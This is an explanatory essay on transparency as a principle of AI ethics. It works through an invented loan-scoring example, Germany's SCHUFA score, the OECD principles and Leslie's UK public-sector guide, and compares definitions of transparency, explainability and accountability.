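# Transparency as a principle of AI ethics: explaining and justifying AI decisions to the people they affect

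## Automated decisions and the demand for reasons

In the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI), transparency is the principle that those who build or use an AI system should be able to explain to the people it affects how and why it produced a decision, and to justify both the decision and the way the system was built. The principle applies above all when an organisation uses software to decide something important to a person, such as a loan, a job application or a claim for benefits. Organisations made such decisions long before they had computers, and in many settings they had to give reasons. The demand for transparency extends that expectation to decisions made partly or wholly by statistical models.

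### From inputs to a decision

Most of these systems work in the same way. An organisation uses a model, meaning a rule that turns inputs into an output, to convert facts about a person into a numerical score. The score usually stands for a prediction, such as how likely the person is to repay. The organisation then applies a further rule, often a simple cut-off, to get from the score to a decision. A reason for the score does not by itself justify a refusal, because a lender can have a sound score and still set the cut-off badly. The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), from the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses a broader definition that also covers chatbots. In its current wording, an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions".

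An invented lender will serve as the example. It scores each applicant with this formula:

Score = 20 + 0.8 × income in thousands − 6 × missed payments + 2 × years at current address

A lender gives a loan to anyone who scores 50 points or more. One applicant earns 30 thousand a year, has missed one payment and has lived at her current address for two years. She starts with 20 points, gains 24 for her income, loses 6 for the missed payment and gains 4 for her address. Her total is 42, so the lender refuses her. She is the decision subject, the person the lender's decision is about.

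Nothing in the formula shows where the 0.8, the 6 and the 2 came from. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes three ways to set such numbers. People can write the rule themselves and have programmers turn it into software, as many government agencies do with their eligibility policies. A program can learn to copy the past judgements of human staff. Or it can search past records, here the repayment histories of earlier borrowers, for patterns that predict an outcome, and set the weights to match. The method affects how the lender can justify a decision. If a credit committee settled on six points for a missed payment, a member can explain why. If a program found the six points in the data, the lender's reason is a fact about other people, that earlier borrowers with missed payments defaulted more often.

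A real score now works in much the same way. In March 2026 SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, replaced a method that used 250 criteria with one that uses twelve, after long criticism that the old one was opaque, according to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany's SCHUFA credit score system?*. The new score is the sum of the points for each criterion and ranges from 100 to 999. Banks use it alongside other data. SCHUFA calls it the first completely transparent credit score in the world. One criterion is time at the current address. SCHUFA's *Age of the current address* explains that a person gets no points for the first seven months, then 6 points, then more each year up to 63 in the tenth year, and the full 94 after twenty years. SCHUFA says it does this because, statistically, people who have moved recently have a higher risk of payment difficulties.

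Organisations use the score in different ways. In a fully automated process, the software compares 42 with 50 and sends out the refusal without anyone looking at the case. Elsewhere, a loan officer sees the 42, reads the file and decides for himself. He is then the implementer, the person who uses a system's output in making a decision. The distinction is less clear in practice, because an officer who always follows the score adds little to the decision. UK data protection rules therefore treat a decision as solely automated when it lacks *meaningful* human involvement, as the law firm Wiggin explains. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many of those who automate recruitment were likely relying on solely automated decisions. According to the legal publisher Chambers,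 they did not realise this. The sample was small, but ICO (2026), a draft impact assessment published that May, also noted evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently.

### What the applicant might want to know

The refused applicant will probably first ask which facts counted. The formula used her income, the missed payment and her time at the address. It did not include her savings or the reason she missed the payment. Knowing which facts counted helps people correct errors as well as understand the decision. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that someone facing a loan officer can say that the credit file contains a mistake, while an automated process may give them no chance to do so. They also describe a system for deciding who should get a state-funded carer, in which one field recorded whether the person had any foot problems. After visiting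 an amputee, an assessor entered that the person had none.

She may also ask what she could change. She is eight points short, and either ten thousand more in income or four more years at the same address would close the gap, though waiting four years would be little help if she needs the money now.

German consumers have put much the same question to SCHUFA. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a review by the federation of German consumer organisations, draws on cases that came to consumer advice centres between March and May 2026. The federation looked at especially striking cases, which cannot show how common such complaints are but do show what people ask about a score whose points are public. One man objected that consumers could not see which factors had changed his rating or how to improve it. Another knew one factor and disliked it, because he regularly compares prices and switches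 provider, and he loses points for switching. Some said they now felt forced to arrange their contracts around the score.

It is harder to ask, and to answer, whether the rule is fair. The lender can truthfully say that it treats everyone alike, since the formula gives the same score to any two people with the same three facts. But this rules out only one kind of arbitrariness. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan use a distinction from the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman between decisions that are inconsistent and decisions that lack a good basis. A coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' shoes may be perfectly consistent, but the choice is still arbitrary because shoe colour has nothing to do with winning races. Software is good at applying a rule consistently, but it does nothing to give the rule a good basis.

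A statistical basis may not satisfy the applicant either. "What has my flat to do with my finances?" one consumer in Hesse asked about the SCHUFA score. SCHUFA's published answer is that recent movers are a higher risk. But the consumer seems to be asking whether a correlation across millions of people is a good enough reason to lower this particular person's score for moving house. A 22-year-old in Saxony similarly complained that the score counts the ordinary circumstances of being young as risk factors. Explaining the points in more detail would not settle either complaint.

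It can also be unclear who answers for the decision. In the loan example, the candidates include the lender that chose the cut-off, the firm that built the model, the bureau that supplied the record of the missed payment, and any employee who signed the letter. Each can blame another. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn that software often makes a decision seem to come from no one. One of the German complainants wrote to SCHUFA in early April asking for information and a correction, and had heard nothing by 3 May. Another asked for a review and learned only that the score was correct and could not be changed. The consequences can be far worse when an institution treats a computer's output as settled. Over some twenty years, British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud based on output from flawed software.

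A lender might object that human loan officers have prejudices too and cannot say exactly how they reached a decision, so a formula should not be held to a higher standard. The textbook chapter replies that this is the wrong comparison, because banks and universities seldom leave an important decision to one person's private judgement. They use written criteria, set procedures and appeals. The legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, whom the chapter quotes, argues that institutions require reasons precisely because human decision-makers are inscrutable and prone to bias and error. On this view, the opacity of the human mind can hardly excuse a lender from giving reasons when it uses software. The argument is persuasive for organisations that already owed people reasons. It applies less to private firms that never did, and Creel and Hellman note that companies are often legally free to decide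 on poor grounds.

### Three sources of opacity

An applicant who is refused without explanation cannot tell why the explanation is missing. There are at least three possible reasons, and they call for different remedies. In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) distinguishes opacity caused by corporate or state secrecy, by a lack of technical knowledge, and by the nature of machine learning and the scale on which it operates.

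With secrecy, the lender knows how the formula works but keeps it private. It may regard the formula as a trade secret, or fear that applicants will game it, for instance by lying about when they moved. Larsson and Heintz (2020), in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, list both motives, and the second is sometimes legitimate, since too much openness can defeat the purpose of some systems. Secrecy is simple to fix in principle, because someone with the authority to do so can make the lender publish the formula, or at least show it to a regulator.

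Publishing a lending formula does not help people who cannot understand it. The loan formula needs only school arithmetic, but plenty of people would struggle with it, and many more would not know what it means for a program to have "learned" the 0.8 from data. Larsson and Heintz therefore count ordinary users' basic understanding as part of transparency. The remedy is either to educate the public or to give the explanation in terms people already know. SCHUFA says it switched from percentages to points for clarity, so that people could add up their own score.

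Complexity is the hardest of the three to overcome, because it can leave even a model's builders unable to explain its decisions. In the loan formula, a missed payment lowers every applicant's score by six points. Suppose instead that the lender used a model with hundreds of inputs and millions of numbers that no person chose, and that the effect of a missed payment depended on the applicant's income, the month she missed it and dozens of other facts. The lender's engineers could print out all those numbers and still be unable to say why she scored 42. People call such a model a black box. Reading the code would not help much because, as Larsson and Heintz explain, the difficulty tends to arise from how the algorithm and its training data combine.

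One way to make automated decisions easier to explain is to use a simpler model. *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, the OECD's commentary on its own principle, cautions that this may make some systems less accurate, because it can require reducing the variables to a set small enough for people to understand. It may also raise costs, which would burden smaller firms most.

These sources can overlap in a single system, and an organisation has some incentive to cite the one that suits it. It is more comfortable to tell a refused applicant "the model is too complex to explain" than "we would rather not say", and she cannot check which is true.

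### How transparency became a standard principle

Transparency was a political catchword well before people applied it to AI. Larsson and Heintz found that academic use of the term rose steadily from the 1990s, when anti-corruption campaigners took it up. They report that financial crises and company scandals then spread it through economic debate. They add that people habitually speak of understanding as seeing, so "transparent" sounds good and "black box" sounds bad before anyone has specified what should be visible, or to whom.

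Governments adopted the principle for AI in 2019. In April, an expert group advising the European Commission made transparency one of its seven requirements for trustworthy AI. In May, the OECD's member countries adopted their Recommendation, the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from it a month later. The OECD revised the text in 2023 and 2024. The Recommendation is not legally binding, but countries that sign up agree to do their best to follow it.

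Principle 1.3 of the Recommendation, "Transparency and explainability", calls on organisations that develop or run AI systems to provide "meaningful information, appropriate to the context", for four purposes. In the loan applicant's case, this would roughly mean that the lender should help people understand in general what its system can and cannot do, tell the applicant that she is dealing with an AI system, explain in plain language the data, factors or logic that led to her score, and give her the information she needs to challenge the result.

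Under OECD principle 1.3, the duty to tell a loan applicant about the factors and logic behind a decision holds only "where feasible and useful", and a lender with a black-box model could try to use that phrase to avoid explaining its decision. The OECD attached no such condition to the information she needs to challenge the decision, although it is hard to see how she could do so without knowing what counted against her. Principle 1.3 also doesn't cover whether the rule is fair, which falls under principle 1.2 on human rights and fairness, or who answers for it, which falls under principle 1.5 on accountability.

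By then transparency was already the most common principle in AI ethics guidelines, according to a 2019 review of 84 of them cited by Larsson and Heintz. *Consensus and Gaps in AI Ethics*, a 2026 preprint that analyses 200 guidelines from 2014 to 2022, finds it in 82.5% of them, ahead of reliability and fairness. *Ethics Without Teeth?* (2026), which covers 54 declarations from 2017 to 2025, finds it in all the European national declarations and three quarters of the Asian ones, but in only 40 to 60% of the nine issued by major international bodies. A single researcher coded these declarations, taking the principles from each one's own list, so a declaration that covers transparency under another heading may have been counted as omitting it.

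The guidelines agree much less about what anyone should do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the 84 documents converged on five principles but not on a method for putting them into practice. Sebastião and Dias (2025), in *AI Transparency*, compared frameworks from China, the United States, the European Union and the OECD and also found a need for more concrete guidance. David Leslie's guide for the UK public sector, published in the same year as the OECD text, was an early attempt to provide it. The guide treats both explaining and justifying a decision as part of transparency.

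## What the transparency principle asks for

David Leslie's *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019) is a guide for department and delivery leads, the officials responsible for getting government AI projects built and into use. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, published it with two government bodies as the country's official public sector guidance on the subject. Leslie's definition of transparency could apply to any organisation that makes decisions about people, so the refused loan applicant is a fair test of it, even though he did not have private lenders in mind.

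### The framework around the principle

Leslie starts from a gap in responsibility. When people do work that takes intelligence, others expect them to have good reasons for their decisions and hold them to account for how they treat people. AI systems now do some of this work, but nobody can hold a program to account. The people who design and use the system therefore have to answer for it. The guide offers them three layers of help.

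The most general layer is a set of "SUM values", so named because Leslie hopes they will support, underwrite and motivate responsible work. The four values are to respect people's dignity, connect with others openly and inclusively, care for everyone's wellbeing, and protect justice and the public interest. Leslie draws them from bioethics and human rights, and wants teams to use them early to judge whether a project is ethically permissible.

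The four "FAST Track Principles" come next: fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency. Fairness requires at least that a system does not harm people through bias or discrimination. Accountability requires that humans answer for every stage of the work and that others can audit it. Sustainability covers a system's effects on people and society, and its technical safety. Transparency requires a team to explain and justify what it has done. The most practical layer, a governance framework, assigns the resulting duties to particular people at particular stages of a project.

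Leslie describes two of the four principles, fairness and sustainability, as qualities of a system, and the other two, transparency and accountability, as the means by which people justify the system and take responsibility for it. For example, fairness is a quality of a loan formula, and transparency is how the lender shows that the formula is fair.

### Two meanings of one word

Leslie builds the AI principle of transparency from two everyday meanings of the word. A window is transparent because people can see through it. A public inquiry is transparent when it is open to inspection and free of secrets, so that people can explain and justify how it was run. The first meaning becomes *interpretability*, the ability to know how and why a model behaved as it did and so to understand the rationale for its decision. The second becomes *justifiability*, which concerns whether the case for using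 the system, and for its decisions, is sound.

The resulting definition has two parts. Those who design and use an AI system must be able to tell the people it affects, in everyday language, "how and why a model performed the way it did" in a specific context. They must also be able to justify both the outcome and the processes behind the system's design and use on grounds of "ethical permissibility", "discriminatory non-harm" and "public trustworthiness".

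The words "be able to" limit the duty. A lender doesn't have to send every applicant a full account of how it built its formula, but it must have one ready. Leslie also accepts some secrecy to protect confidential information and to stop people from gaming the system.

The guide refers throughout to the three counts on which a team must justify itself. Leslie sets out what belongs under each in a diagram he calls the AI Transparency Map. The questions in the right-hand column apply the three counts to the invented lender.

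| Criterion | What it covers | A question for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical permissibility | The SUM values | Is it acceptable to count a recent house move against someone? |
| Non-discrimination | Fairness in the data, the design, the outcomes and the way staff use the system | Does the address criterion shut out some groups more than others, and is there a good enough reason for it? |
| Safety and public trust | Accuracy, reliability, security and robustness | How often does the score mark a reliable borrower as a bad risk? |

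### Three tasks, and what each would mean for the applicant

Leslie then separates the process that led to a decision from the decision itself. A team has to justify the process, and it has to both explain and justify the decision. A lender can do well at one of these three tasks and badly at another.

**Justifying the process** means showing that the team considered permissibility, fairness and safety throughout. For the loan, the team would need to explain where the repayment records came from and whether they included enough people like the applicant, with modest incomes and a recent move. It would also need to explain why it used time at the current address, and how it checked that this was not a proxy, an input that stands in for something else, such as age or ethnicity. Finally, it would need to report how the formula performed in tests before the launch, what the lender has monitored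 since, and who set the cut-off at 50 points and why.

The lender would need records made at the time to support all this, since anyone can claim afterwards to have taken fairness seriously. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what organisations should record about their decisions, argues that nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that no one wrote down. Few applicants will want to read such a file, but a journalist, a regulator or a debt adviser acting for the applicant might.

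Leslie asks for the outcome to be explained in plain language and in a way that is "socially meaningful". He means that the explanation should describe the decision in terms of the ordinary practices and relationships it concerns, not just repeat the mathematics in words.

He supports this with an account of how people reason. They follow logical steps, they grasp what each step is for, they understand the social setting, and they judge right and wrong. Publishing the loan formula takes care of the logic, but in that narrow sense every model is transparent, even a neural network with a hundred million parameters, because it only applies fixed operations to numbers. Saying that the 6 is a deduction for each missed payment tells the applicant what that part of the formula does. She still needs to know what the deduction has to do with her. The lender might write to her like this:

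> We turned down your application because we estimated that the risk of you not repaying was higher than we are willing to accept. We looked at three things. Your income of 30,000 a year counted in your favour. So did your two years at your current address, but only a little, because past borrowers who had moved recently fell behind more often. The payment you missed counted against you, but you would have fallen just short even without it. With an income of 40,000 and everything else the same, we would have approved the loan. We did not look at your savings or at why you missed the payment. If any of these facts is wrong, you can tell us and a member of staff will look at your application again.

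Without the missed payment she would have scored 48, still two points short. Leslie recommends including "what if" comparisons, like the one about her income, where possible. He also wants teams to write the basic explanation for the most disadvantaged people who will receive it and to offer more technical detail to anyone who asks. The lender could therefore keep the letter short and attach the formula.

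**Justifying the outcome** means judging that explanation against the three criteria. This is the task that answers the question from the consumer in Hesse, who asked what his flat had to do with his finances.

Invented figures show what such an answer might involve. Suppose that 16 in every 100 past borrowers who scored about 42 failed to repay, against 11 in every 100 who scored about 50. Suppose also that the lender earns 8 on each loan of 100 that a borrower repays and loses 60 on each default. It breaks even when about 12 borrowers in 100 default. It would lose almost 3 per loan on average by lending to people who score 42 (0.84 × 8 − 0.16 × 60 = −2.88), and earn about 0.5 per loan by lending to people who score 50. The lender would therefore have a financial reason for setting the cut-off at 50, rather than choosing it because it is a round number.

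That is a commercial justification, though, and profit is not one of Leslie's criteria. To show that the refusal was permissible, the lender might argue that a loan the applicant was likely to default on would have hurt her too. To show that it was not discriminatory, the lender would need approval and error rates for different groups, and a good reason for any large gap between them. On safety and public trust, the lender would have to say how accurate its estimates are, and Leslie wants explanations to state their margins of error. If the true default rate at the applicant's score could be anywhere from 10 to 22 in 100, that range includes the break-even point of 12, and the case for refusing her becomes much weaker.

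The same figures mean that 84 of every 100 people with her score would have repaid, and the lender can't tell whether she is one of them. Leslie drafts a standard warning for implementers that the results come from data about populations and do not refer to the individual's actual circumstances. Before turning her down, a loan officer who heeded this warning would ask why she missed the payment.

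The three tasks support one another, but none guarantees the others. The lender could build its formula carefully and still reach an unjustified decision because a clerk typed her income as 30 thousand instead of 40 thousand. With the correct figure, she would have got the loan. If the lender used a black-box model and could not explain the refusal at all, it could not justify the refusal either, because it would have no explanation to check against the criteria.

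How much a team has to explain and justify depends on the system. Leslie's "translation rule" holds that the more human choices and social values designers put into a system, the more they must translate back into everyday terms when they use it. He compares software that looks for early signs of cancer in scans with software that estimates the risk to a child at home. The cancer software's inputs are mostly fragments of images, so there is little social content to clarify, though the hospital still has to justify the software's safety. The child-risk software may use welfare records, mental health records and family criminal history. A social worker has to work out what each of those means for the particular family before acting on the score. The loan formula has only three inputs, but each has a lot of social content. A missed payment can mean that someone is careless with money, or that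 a direct debit failed when she changed banks.

### Does the definition take in too much?

A different lender might publish its entire formula, which takes ten points off anyone born abroad, and its directors might say openly that they would rather not lend to immigrants. Most people would call this lender unjust but transparent. By Leslie's definition it is not transparent, because nobody can demonstrate that a discriminatory decision is non-discriminatory. Since the definition includes fairness and safety in transparency, the word no longer names a separate virtue. It doesn't distinguish a lender that discriminates secretly from one that discriminates openly, though the open one is much easier to challenge.

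The problem can arise with real scores too. German consumers could object to particular criteria in the SCHUFA score partly because the bureau had started to publish the points. If they are right that some of those criteria are unfair, then on a strict reading of the definition SCHUFA was not transparent before the change and still isn't, even though publishing the points was a real improvement.

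The trouble goes back to the dictionary entry that Leslie paraphrases, in which people can justify a transparent process "because it is open to inspection". Openness there makes the justification possible. His own definition of justifiability replaces openness with the soundness of the justification. The guide is not entirely consistent, because its opening list of goals presents transparency as a way of making a project justifiable, which suggests that the two are separate.

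Leslie's account of reasons contains a reply to the objection, though he does not discuss it. He argues that the facts that weighed in a score are the reasons for its conclusion, and that anyone who offers reasons is claiming that they are good ones. The reasons must therefore stand up to criticism, "whether or not we ultimately agree with the decision". He also says that a decision subject is likely to want, among other things, a fair and reasonable decision that makes sense to her and the chance to find out what she could change. Telling the loan applicant that the missed payment took six points off her score helps her see what to change. But she still can't judge whether the decision was reasonable, because she doesn't know why a missed payment takes off six points rather than two, or what evidence the lender has. Reasons she cannot assess are of little use to her, so the duty to explain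 must come with a duty to justify.

Henin and Le Métayer, whose work *Record Sufficiency* summarises, also argue that explainability cannot by itself make an algorithmic decision legitimate, and that explanations and justifications are different in kind. In *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts on the regulation and design of AI. The experts sorted cards describing ways to explain or contest decisions, then discussed a French welfare agency's fraud-detection algorithm from the viewpoint of a claimant it had flagged. Based on the interviews, the researchers distinguished descriptive explainability, which roughly concerns how a system works, from normative explainability, which roughly concerns whether its use is right. The participants also stressed that explaining decisions and letting people contest them achieve little if the policy behind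 the system has the wrong values. The researchers recruited partly through their own networks in Europe, so the study is better evidence of how specialists use these terms than of what claimants need.

The reply shows that the lender owes the applicant more than a list of factors, but not that the lender's decision must be justified for the lender to be transparent. The duty to give people what they need to assess a decision is separate from the duty to make a decision that survives their assessment. The lender that openly excludes immigrants fulfils the first duty, since everyone can examine its reasons and see that they are bad.

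Loi and colleagues have proposed a standard, "design publicity", that stops at that point. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) describes it as communicating what people need to assess whether an algorithmic decision is justified. This works better as a definition of transparency, because it keeps Leslie's insight that people need reasons they can test and leaves whether those reasons are good to the principle of fairness. Leslie's stronger version is still a sensible standard for a whole project. The difference hardly matters to a government department that follows the guide, because the department has to meet the fairness principle anyway. It matters more to an outsider who reads that a lender "is not transparent" and cannot tell whether the lender hid something or did something wrong. Reporting on the three tasks separately would avoid most of the confusion, because readers would see that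 the openly discriminatory lender had explained its outcomes but failed to justify them.

A harder question is who decides whether a justification has succeeded. "Demonstrate" suggests an agreed standard of proof. There are recognised ways to measure accuracy, but there is no agreed standard for whether it is acceptable to hold a house move against someone. Leslie says that understanding comes through dialogue, and that teams should hear reasons from everyone affected and discuss how to weigh the SUM values when they conflict. But he does not say what happens if the lender and the applicant still disagree after hearing each other's reasons. In practice, the lender would then judge its own case unless a court or regulator stepped in.

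### What later versions kept and changed

Leslie was already working with the ICO when he wrote the guide. Their joint project on explaining AI decisions included citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry and led to guidance from the ICO and the Turing Institute in 2020. The guidance keeps the distinction between process and outcome but words it more simply. In the ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, process-based explanations cover how an organisation governs its system across design and use, and outcome-based explanations cover what happened in a particular decision. The guidance adds six types of explanation: the rationale for a decision, who is responsible, the data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact.

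In the 2019 guide, explaining a decision was one part of transparency. This had begun to change when *Explaining decisions made with AI* (Leslie and Briggs, 2021), a training workbook on an AI-assisted recruitment tool, listed "be transparent" as one of four principles of explainability, along with being accountable, considering context and reflecting on impacts.

The UK's National AI Strategy of 2021 recommended updating and expanding the original guide, and the institute spent the next two years turning it into eight workbooks for civil servants. The introduction to the series, *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), keeps the SUM values and the governance framework but replaces the FAST principles with six "SSAFE-D" principles: sustainability, safety, accountability, fairness, explainability and data stewardship. Explainability replaces transparency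 in the list, but the principle is the same. The workbook defines it as the ability to explain and justify both a project's processes and the outcomes that AI supports.

The longer definition changed less. The Alan Turing Institute's *Transparency and Explainability*, a page of later teaching material, repeats the two dictionary meanings and the step from them to interpretability and justifiability almost word for word, but it changes the criteria of justification. A team must now show that its process and its decision are sustainable, safe, fair and "driven by responsibly managed data". These are four of the other five SSAFE-D principles, so a team must satisfy even more of the framework to count as transparent, which strengthens the objection that the definition is too broad.

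The six types of explanation partly make up for this, because a team can address each one separately. The responsibility explanation would also tell the loan applicant who is accountable at each stage, how to ask for a human review and how long it would take, which the three tasks of 2019 did not spell out. If a loan officer made the final decision with the help of the score, the material requires the lender to explain how and why the officer reached that judgement, as well as what the model did.

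Leslie wrote his guide to complement the UK's Data Ethics Framework. *Building trust in data and AI*, a 2025 post on the official Data in government blog, announced that a refreshed version would be called the Data and AI Ethics Framework and would include a self-assessment tool for project teams. The Alan Turing Institute has shortened the title of its seventh workbook from "AI Transparency and Explainability in Practice" in the 2023 series to "AI Explainability in Practice" in the current list of modules on its *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* site.

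## How transparency differs from explainability and disclosure

Leslie counts explaining a decision as one part of transparency. Other writers treat the two as separate, or as parts of a broader concept, and some deny that transparency is an ethical principle. The choice of definition matters in practice because a lender can count as transparent under one definition but not another. Many people would call a lender transparent if it published its code, even if the applicants it refused could not read it.

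### Where different writers draw the line

Transparency most commonly refers to a system as a whole, and explainability to its results. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) describes transparency as openness about how people design, train, validate and deploy a system, and explainability as giving reasons for its outputs that people can understand and act on. By these definitions, the invented lender is transparent if it reveals where its repayment records came from and how it tested its formula. The formula is explainable if the lender can tell the applicant why she scored 42.

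*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) describes interpretability and explainability as the two main components of transparency. Under its proposed definitions, people with no technical background must be able to understand a transparent system, while an explainable system only has to give reasons that experts in the field can follow. A credit-scoring system could therefore be explainable without being transparent if a credit analyst could follow its reasons but an applicant could not.

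Lipton's 2018 taxonomy reverses the order, making interpretability the general term and placing transparency and post-hoc explanations under it. Post-hoc explanations are accounts of an output that a separate method produces afterwards. Even specialists mix up these schemes. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) arranged Lipton's terms incorrectly and credited two other researchers with defining explainability, when they had defined interpretability. Later notes corrected both mistakes and attributed the one about Lipton to an oversight.

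Ethics guidelines also use the word "transparency" inconsistently. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed 84 guidelines and found that transparency was the most common principle, appearing in 73 of them. But the guidelines used the word for explainability, interpretability and other kinds of communication and disclosure, so some of this agreement is only on the word and not on what it means.

Disclosure is the least demanding of these ideas because it only requires making information available. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) uses Stohl's distinction between visibility, where people can access the information, and transparency, where they can also engage with it. An organisation can find out which it has achieved by evaluating whether the information it gives users leaves them with an adequate understanding of a system, including its limitations and uncertainties.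 *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, includes this evaluation among its measures.

In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, Floridi and Cowls (2019) prefer a broader term, explicability, which combines intelligibility ("how does it work?") with accountability ("who is responsible for the way it works?"). They compared six prominent sets of AI principles, 47 principles in all, and found a close match with four principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and promoting justice. All six sets also referred to a need to understand AI decisions and hold someone to account for them, under names such as "transparency", "accountability" and "intelligibility". Floridi and Cowls made this a fifth principle, using the term explicability, which they and colleagues had proposed in *AI4People* (2018).

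Floridi and Cowls's explicability and Leslie's transparency both combine understanding with an ethical requirement. Leslie requires the decision to be justified, while Floridi and Cowls require someone to be responsible for it. If a lender can name the director who approved an unfair rule, someone is responsible for the decisions made under it, but those decisions are still not justified. Leslie's guide also uses the word "explicability", but only for the explaining half of transparency.

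The table sets out the six terms as they apply to the loan.

| Term | Meaning | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Making information available, whether or not anyone can understand or use it | The lender posts its formula online |
| Interpretability | The degree to which a human can understand how and why a model produced its output | Anyone who knows school arithmetic can follow the formula |
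| Explainability | The capacity to give a person understandable reasons for an output | The lender can tell the applicant what counted for and against her |
| Transparency, as Leslie defines it | Being able to explain a decision, and to justify it and the process behind it | The lender can also defend the cut-off and the use of her address |
| Explicability, as Floridi and Cowls define it | Intelligibility together with accountability | The lender can show how the score works and who is responsible for it |
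| Accountability | Having to answer for a decision, and to put it right if it was wrong | The applicant can make the lender review the refusal |

### Is transparency an ethical principle?

Turilli and Floridi (2009), in *The ethics of information transparency*, argue that it is not. They were writing about organisations in general, and by transparency they mean an organisation's choice of which information to make accessible to whom. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

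1. An ethical principle cannot be ethically neutral.
2. Transparency consists in disclosing information.
3. Disclosing information can be ethically neutral, as when a computer's operating system lets its user know that new emails have arrived.
4. Transparency is therefore not an ethical principle in itself.

They do not state the first premise, but the argument needs it.

Turilli and Floridi call transparency a "pro-ethical condition", meaning that disclosing information can enable or impair the ethical principles it bears on. Some principles, such as accountability, safety and informed consent, depend on information. When Ford recalled 13 million Firestone tyres that were prone to blow-outs, drivers' safety depended on the public finding out. Other principles, such as privacy, restrict the flow of information, and transparency supports them by telling people what the restrictions are, as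 a consent form does. Disclosure can also do harm. Easier access to medical records, for example, may help research that saves lives but expose the patients to fraud.

Turilli and Floridi add that an organisation should disclose how it produced its information, because outsiders cannot otherwise tell whether it did so accurately and fairly. If the lender reports that 16 in 100 borrowers with a score of 42 defaulted, outsiders can learn little from the figure unless the lender also explains what it counted as a default.

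The first premise of the argument is doubtful. Honesty is clearly an ethical principle, yet very little depends on telling a stranger the right time. A defender of transparency in AI could say that the principle concerns decisions that affect people, and that an email alert is not such a decision. Neutral cases show that disclosure is sometimes unimportant, which is consistent with the defender's view.

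The harm that disclosure can do is a better reason for caution, though some of the examples do not fit. Turilli and Floridi cite Enron and other companies whose misleading accounts damaged accountability. But they also say that the information in "information transparency" has to be true, so false accounts are a failure of transparency, not a harm it caused. The medical records example does fit. Even so, a principle can conflict with other values and still be a principle. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, points out that the four principles of medical ethics are usually regarded as prima facie duties, which hold unless something weightier overrides them, and proposes treating explicability the same way.

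The argument does not apply to Leslie's version of transparency, but only because he includes ethical standards in the definition. In his sense, a team is transparent when it can show that a decision about people is permissible, fair and safe, and that is never ethically neutral. Leslie more or less accepts that the ethical content all comes from these standards when he describes transparency as a means and takes the criteria from fairness and sustainability. Without those criteria, only the ability to explain remains, and an explanation can be trivial or harmful like any other disclosure. For example, a detailed account of a lender's fraud checks would be most useful to fraudsters. Leslie therefore agrees with Turilli and Floridi on most of what transparency does and disagrees mainly about what to call it.

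Floridi's later work includes explicability among his five principles, but this need not mean he changed his mind, because Floridi and Cowls describe its role as "enabling the other principles". Explicability also includes accountability, which the 2009 paper had already listed as an ethical principle that depends on information. It therefore combines an enabling condition with one of the principles that the condition supports.

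### Transparent to whom, and for what

Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022), in *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, distinguish transparency from openness. Openness is an attitude, so only people and organisations can have it, whereas transparency is a state of affairs that can come about without anyone being open. When Edward Snowden leaked documents about surveillance by the US National Security Agency, the agency became more transparent but no more open. An organisation can also be open without being transparent, as when it willingly publishes documents that nobody can understand.

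In their definition, transparency always concerns some object X, an audience A and a purpose P. It exists when information about X has four attributes and is enough for A to achieve P:

- **Available:** the information exists. If nobody at the lender recorded why the cut-off is 50, there is nothing to pass on.
- **Accessible:** the audience can get it. A lender can prevent this by claiming a trade secret, or by burying the information in a footnote.
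- **Understandable:** the audience can grasp how the pieces fit together. At a minimum an expert must be able to, but what counts as understandable also depends on the abilities of the person asking.
- **Relevant:** it answers the question that the audience has.

Suppose the lender publishes only its formula. An applicant who wants to qualify next year can work out that she would need ten thousand more in income. If she suspects that a clerk mistyped her income, the formula doesn't help, because it doesn't show what the clerk entered. A campaign group would need approval rates for different groups to tell whether the lender treats migrants fairly, and a regulator would need the repayment records to check the cut-off. Whether the formula is transparent therefore depends on who is using it and for what purpose.

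The mistyped income also shows why X needs to be specific. The philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes between knowledge of the algorithm as a whole, of the code that implements it, and of a particular run of the program. The applicant knows the algorithm but lacks information about the run that produced her score.

This flexibility could let a lender choose an undemanding audience and purpose and then declare itself transparent. In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) offer a way to limit that choice. They define a system as transparent to someone to the degree that it can answer that person's *legitimate* questions, those that follow from the person's rights, obligations and responsibilities. They tried the idea on an AI recruitment tool that a Swedish municipality was assessing before using it. A rejected candidate who asks why is asking about the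 whole hiring process, and the supplier and the municipality may each hold only part of the answer.

Brännström and colleagues deliberately leave out of their definition whether the person would understand the answer. They reason that no explanation can be truthful, however well presented, if the information is missing. They also expect people to understand the answers fairly well when the questions arise from their roles. That seems plausible for a recruiter or an auditor, but much less so for a loan applicant, who may have a right to ask about a statistical model without knowing any statistics. Hayes and colleagues' definition serves the applicant better because it includes understanding.

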